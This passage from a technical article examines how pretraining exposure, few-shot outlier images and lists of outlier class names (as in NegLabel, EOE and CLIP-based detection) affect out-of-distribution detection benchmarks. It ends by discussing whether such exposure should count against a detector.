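The combined network's 96.2% is about the same as the human score. Fort and his co-authors did the task themselves and estimated an AUROC of 96%, though they only had to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes. In 2018, OE with web photographs added just 0.3 points on this pair. The networks differ too much for an exact comparison, but pretraining seems to have raised the score far more here than declared training outliers did.

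Exposure to the classes doesn't explain all of the gain. The larger BiT network also learned from ImageNet-21K labels and was slightly more accurate than the ViT-B/16, but its AUROC with the Mahalanobis distance was 5.4 points lower. The type of network or the way it was trained must also matter.

The DINO row helps separate the effect of labels from that of images. DINO pretrains without labels, and Fort and colleagues describe this network as also pretrained on ImageNet-21K. They compared it with a ViT pretrained with labels, stopping that ViT's fine-tuning early so that both had about the same accuracy. The ViT pretrained with labels scored 4.3 points higher with the Mahalanobis distance and 7.5 points higher with MSP. Labels in pretraining therefore probably help, but a network pretrained only on unlabelled photographs still beats the earlier 85%. To rule out exposure, a benchmark would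 have to exclude the images as well as the labels.

### Does the gain depend on having seen the test classes?

Pretraining might help the network detect trucks because it learned about trucks, or because it learned better features in general, which would also help with objects it had never seen. The results above can't distinguish these explanations because ImageNet-21K covers the kinds of objects in CIFAR-10.

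*In or Out?* provides some evidence for better general features. It compared ImageNet-1K classifiers with different kinds of pretraining on NINCO, the hand-checked outlier set. With MSP, the error rate fell roughly in line with rising accuracy. With the best detector for each network, the networks trained on ImageNet-1K alone all performed about equally, while most of those pretrained on ImageNet-21K did much better. A pretrained BiT network with only 82% accuracy beat every network without pretraining.

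Pretraining on a larger collection did not always improve outlier detection more. Four ViTs pretrained with CLIP, which learns from 400 million images and their captions, had some of the highest accuracies after fine-tuning but were surprisingly poor at detecting outliers. The same was true of an EfficientNet that had also learned from JFT-300M, another very large collection. If exposure to the test classes were all that mattered, these networks should have detected outliers at least as well as those pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-21K.

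The paper also tested directly whether ImageNet-21K pretraining helped more with the NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K than with the others, and found no substantial difference. This is the most relevant result here, but NINCO has only 64 classes and their error rates vary widely, so the comparison could miss a moderate effect.

Pretraining on a class also doesn't guarantee that a detector will reject it as an outlier. "Fur seal" is an ImageNet-21K class, yet the best detector in the paper, which used a ViT pretrained on that collection, accepted nearly all the Galápagos fur seals as inliers. Fine-tuning may have moved fur seals closer to sea lions in feature space, since the new task no longer rewarded the network for separating them.

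An experiment on bacterial DNA avoids the overlap. Fort and colleagues used ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 as ID, 60 discovered between 2011 and 2016 as validation outliers, and 60 discovered later as test outliers. They pretrained a transformer to fill in hidden letters in the DNA sequences. The pretraining data included unlabelled validation sequences but, as described, none from the test classes.

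With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC rose from 64.8% for an earlier convolutional network to 77.5% for the pretrained one. Some of this gain may come from the different network, and DNA is very different from photographs. Still, the result suggests that pretraining can help with classes absent from the pretraining data.

A stricter experiment with images would pretrain two networks in the same way, one on all of ImageNet-21K and the other on a version with the test classes and their close relatives replaced by an equal number of other images. The difference in AUROC between the two networks would measure the benefit of having seen the test classes.

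### Training on a few images of the test classes

Fort and colleagues also tested a setting in which the exposure is deliberate, called few-shot outlier exposure. It works as follows:

1. Take a pretrained network, with or without fine-tuning on the ID classes, and compute the features of the ID training images.
2. Add the features of a few labelled images from each test outlier class.
3. Train a simple linear classifier on all the classes together, repeating the outlier images so that they aren't swamped by the ID images.
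4. Score a test image by the sum of its probabilities for the ID classes.

With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as outliers, the classifier has 110 outputs. The table shows the AUROC for the combined ResNet and ViT.

| Images per outlier class | Outlier images in total | Without fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 88.7% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 20 | 92.9% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 100 | 95.7% | 99.5% |
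| 100 | 1,000 | 97.7% | 99.7% |

The fine-tuned network reached 96.2% without any outlier images, ranking 3.8% of pairs wrongly. Adding ten outlier images, one per class, reduced this error to 1.3%, although part of the improvement could come from replacing the Mahalanobis distance with a new score.

Every outlier class used for testing here also appears in the training outliers, which breaks the rule against shared classes. The results therefore show how easily a pretrained network can learn to reject an outlier class that someone has already identified, but not how well it would reject other classes. To find out, a researcher could use five of the CIFAR-10 classes as training outliers and test on the other five.

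The setting has a practical purpose, however. Fort and colleagues have in mind teams willing to collect a few known outliers for safety, and developers who regularly retrain their systems and can add each newly found outlier to the training data. A high score is relevant to both, as long as readers don't compare it with the score of a method that never had such images.

### Outliers given as words

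With CLIP, a detector can learn about an outlier class from its name alone. CLIP trains one network to turn images into vectors and another to turn text into vectors, so that an image and its caption end up close together. To classify an image, it compares the image's vector with the vectors for phrases such as "a photo of a horse" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training images for the chosen classes.

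The simplest detector for such a model, maximum concept matching (MCM), is a version of MSP that applies a softmax to the similarities between the image and the ID class names and takes the largest value. Fort and colleagues added the names of the test outlier classes and used the total probability of the ID names as the score. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as outliers, this raised the AUROC from 69.5% to 94.7%. With house numbers as outliers, adding only the word "number" raised it from 93.1% to 99.7%.

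Swapping the two CIFAR datasets left the AUROC with both lists of names at 94.68%. This follows from the method, because the probabilities of the two lists add up to one, so swapping inliers and outliers reverses the ranking and leaves the AUROC unchanged. The detector only compares how well the two lists fit an image, and neither list is more "unknown" to it than the other.

#### NegLabel

In practice, nobody has a complete list of the outliers to come. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, therefore propose NegLabel, which uses a long general list of other names, called negative labels. The score is the share of an image's similarity that falls on the ID names:

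S(x) = Σ exp(cos(h, e_i)/τ) / [ Σ exp(cos(h, e_i)/τ) + Σ exp(cos(h, n_j)/τ) ]

Here h is the image vector, e_i are the vectors of the ID names, and n_j are the vectors of the negative labels. The cosine measures how close two vectors are. In CLIP, it is typically about 0.3 for a matching image and text and about 0.1 for a mismatch. The temperature τ is 0.01, which turns this small difference into a very large one.

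As an imaginary example, suppose the ID names are "horse" and "ship". A photograph of a giraffe has a cosine of 0.26 with "horse", 0.12 with "ship", 0.11 with "teapot", 0.27 with "zebra" and 0.30 with "giraffe". Its score depends on which negative labels are on the list:

| Negative labels | Calculation (leaving out negligible terms) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| teapot | e²⁶ / e²⁶ | 1.00 |
| teapot, zebra | e²⁶ / (e²⁶ + e²⁷) | 0.27 |
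| teapot, giraffe | e²⁶ / (e²⁶ + e³⁰) | 0.02 |

Listing the exact name of the test class is enough, and a near relative such as "zebra" also works, so the list doesn't have to contain the test class itself. An unrelated name such as "teapot" doesn't help. But if the list included a name as close as "pony", many photographs of horses would get low scores too.

To limit this risk, Jiang and colleagues take nouns and adjectives from WordNet and keep the 10,000 farthest from the ID names. A candidate's distance is the 5th percentile of its distances to all the ID names. With 1,000 ID names, this is roughly the distance to the 50th closest name, so a word close to only a few ID names can stay on the list.

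They also divide the list into 100 groups, compute the score within each group and average the results. A single accidental match then lowers an ID image's score by at most 0.01. The same limit applies to a correct match, so an outlier usually gets a clearly low score only if the list contains several related names.

With ImageNet-1K as ID and four outlier sets, NegLabel had an average AUROC of 94.2%, compared with 90.8% for MCM. The result varied with the choice of words, and a random list of 10,000 gave 92.0%. The 100 words most distant from the ID names gave 53.2%, little better than chance, whereas 100 random words gave 90.3%. Words very far from the ID names seem to be far from the outliers too.

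#### Names from a language model

In *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) use a language model to propose the outlier class names. Their method, EOE, scores an image by its largest probability for an in-distribution class minus a quarter of its largest probability for an outlier class.

EOE has separate prompts for far, near and fine-grained outliers. Near outliers are categories that look like a given ID class but belong to a different group. Fine-grained outliers are other members of the same group as the ID classes, such as bird species missing from the ID list. Users must therefore know roughly what kind of outliers to expect before choosing a prompt.

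In object detection, *NegAS* (2026) also gets candidates from a language model and keeps those with the lowest minimum similarity to the ID names. Read literally, this rule can keep candidates that are very similar to an ID class. For example, "pony" is close to "horse" but far from "ship", so its minimum similarity is low.

### When does the list contain the test classes?

Cao and colleagues describe EOE as needing no prior knowledge of the outliers. EOE uses no outlier images, but its language model may still generate the names of the test classes. Their fine-grained tests treat half of a dataset's classes as ID and the other half as outliers. For the bird dataset CUB, EOE lists 100 species in the prompt to elicit others, so the answers could well include many of the remaining 100. The model may even have learned the dataset's class list from the web.

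NegLabel draws its candidate labels from WordNet, and ImageNet-21K classes are WordNet entries, so the candidates already include the names of outlier classes taken from ImageNet-21K. NegLabel then selects candidates by their distance from the ID classes, which removes the names of many outlier classes that resemble ID classes and are often the difficult ones.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested the effect of the list in September 2026, using eight vision-language models and several outlier sets, including their own Fi-ImageNet-1k. GPT-5.4 produced its list by proposing 20 classes closely related to each ID class. The last column uses the true names of the test classes. The figures are average FPR95s.

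| Outlier set | ID names only (MCM) | WordNet list | GPT-5.4 list | Both lists | True test names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 41.8% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% | not available |
| Places | 58.7% | 47.7% | 73.4% | 63.1% | not available |
| NINCO | 60.9% | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% | 5.3% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 65.7% | 66.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% | 17.0% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 79.7% | 74.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% | 13.8% |

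The best list depends on the outliers. WordNet contains many plant names, which probably explains its 1.2% on the iNaturalist plants. The GPT-5.4 list contains relatives of the ImageNet-1K classes, few of which are plants, and it does little better there than no list. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the GPT-5.4 list beats WordNet because most of the outliers are close relatives of ID classes. A good score on one outlier set may therefore mainly show that the list suits that set.

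EOE scored 70.2% on Fi-ImageNet-1k with its fine-grained prompt, 78.4% with the far prompt and 83.4% with the near one. Rozumnyi and colleagues used the test outliers to choose both the best of these prompts and the size of the WordNet list, so the figures for EOE and the WordNet list are both somewhat optimistic. EOE's results also had a standard deviation of 7.8 points across lists generated with the same prompt.

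The GPT-5.4 list may also have had a small advantage because the annotators of Fi-ImageNet-1k read descriptions by GPT-5.4 when they named the outliers. The list and the true names may therefore share some of that model's vocabulary. Its 16-point lead over WordNet is probably too large to come from this alone.

With a suitable list, the vision-language models do better on Fi-ImageNet-1k than supervised classifiers. The strongest, SigLIP2-g, had an FPR95 of 51.2% with both lists, compared with 64.4% for the best supervised classifier. On NINCO, however, the eight vision-language models had an average FPR95 of 40.7% with both lists, while eight supervised classifiers, each with its best detector, averaged 27.9%.

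When Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the true names, SigLIP2-g's error on Fi-ImageNet-1k fell to 6.0%. They conclude that the models' features are good enough and that the missing names are the main obstacle. This supports the view that these outliers aren't new to the models, since a model can match a photograph to "Denison barb" only if it has learned something about that fish.

But the list of true names differs from the others both in containing the right names and in leaving out thousands of wrong ones that could match ID images by accident. Adding its 522 names to the GPT-5.4 list would separate these effects. If the error stayed near 14%, missing names would be the whole problem, but if it rose well above that, the wrong names would also be contributing.

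### Should this exposure count against a detector?

The argument for counting pretraining as exposure is that the rule against shared classes exists to support the claim that a detector works on unfamiliar kinds of outliers. Success on trucks is weak evidence for that claim if the network learned about trucks in pretraining or had "truck" on its list of negative labels, just as it would be if trucks were in the declared outlier set.

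The opposing argument is that whether something is an outlier depends on the classifier's labels, not on what the network saw before. Someone who deploys a CIFAR-10 classifier wants it to reject giraffes and has no reason to prefer a network that has never seen one. Most things that people photograph also appear in large web collections, so a test on objects seen in pretraining may predict everyday performance quite well.

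The first argument is more convincing when the aim is to show that a method detects new things, and the second when the aim is to choose a system to use. Pretraining exposure also matters when researchers compare methods. If a detector on a pretrained ViT beats OE on a small network trained from scratch, the ViT may be the only reason.

Whichever argument one accepts, readers need to know whether the model saw the test classes during pretraining. Researchers could state which data the network was pretrained on, whether it was trained with labels or captions, and how many of the test classes appear there by name. For methods that use words, they could also publish the word list and report separate scores for test classes on and off it. Fi-ImageNet-1k allows this separate scoring because each of its outliers has a verified name. If the pretraining data aren't public, researchers can only state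 that the overlap is unknown.

To test detection of classes that are new to the pretrained model, researchers could choose classes by date, as in the bacteria experiment. For example, they could use products that first went on sale after the pretraining data was collected. Such classes are scarce, though, and many would look much like older ones, as a new phone model looks like earlier phones.
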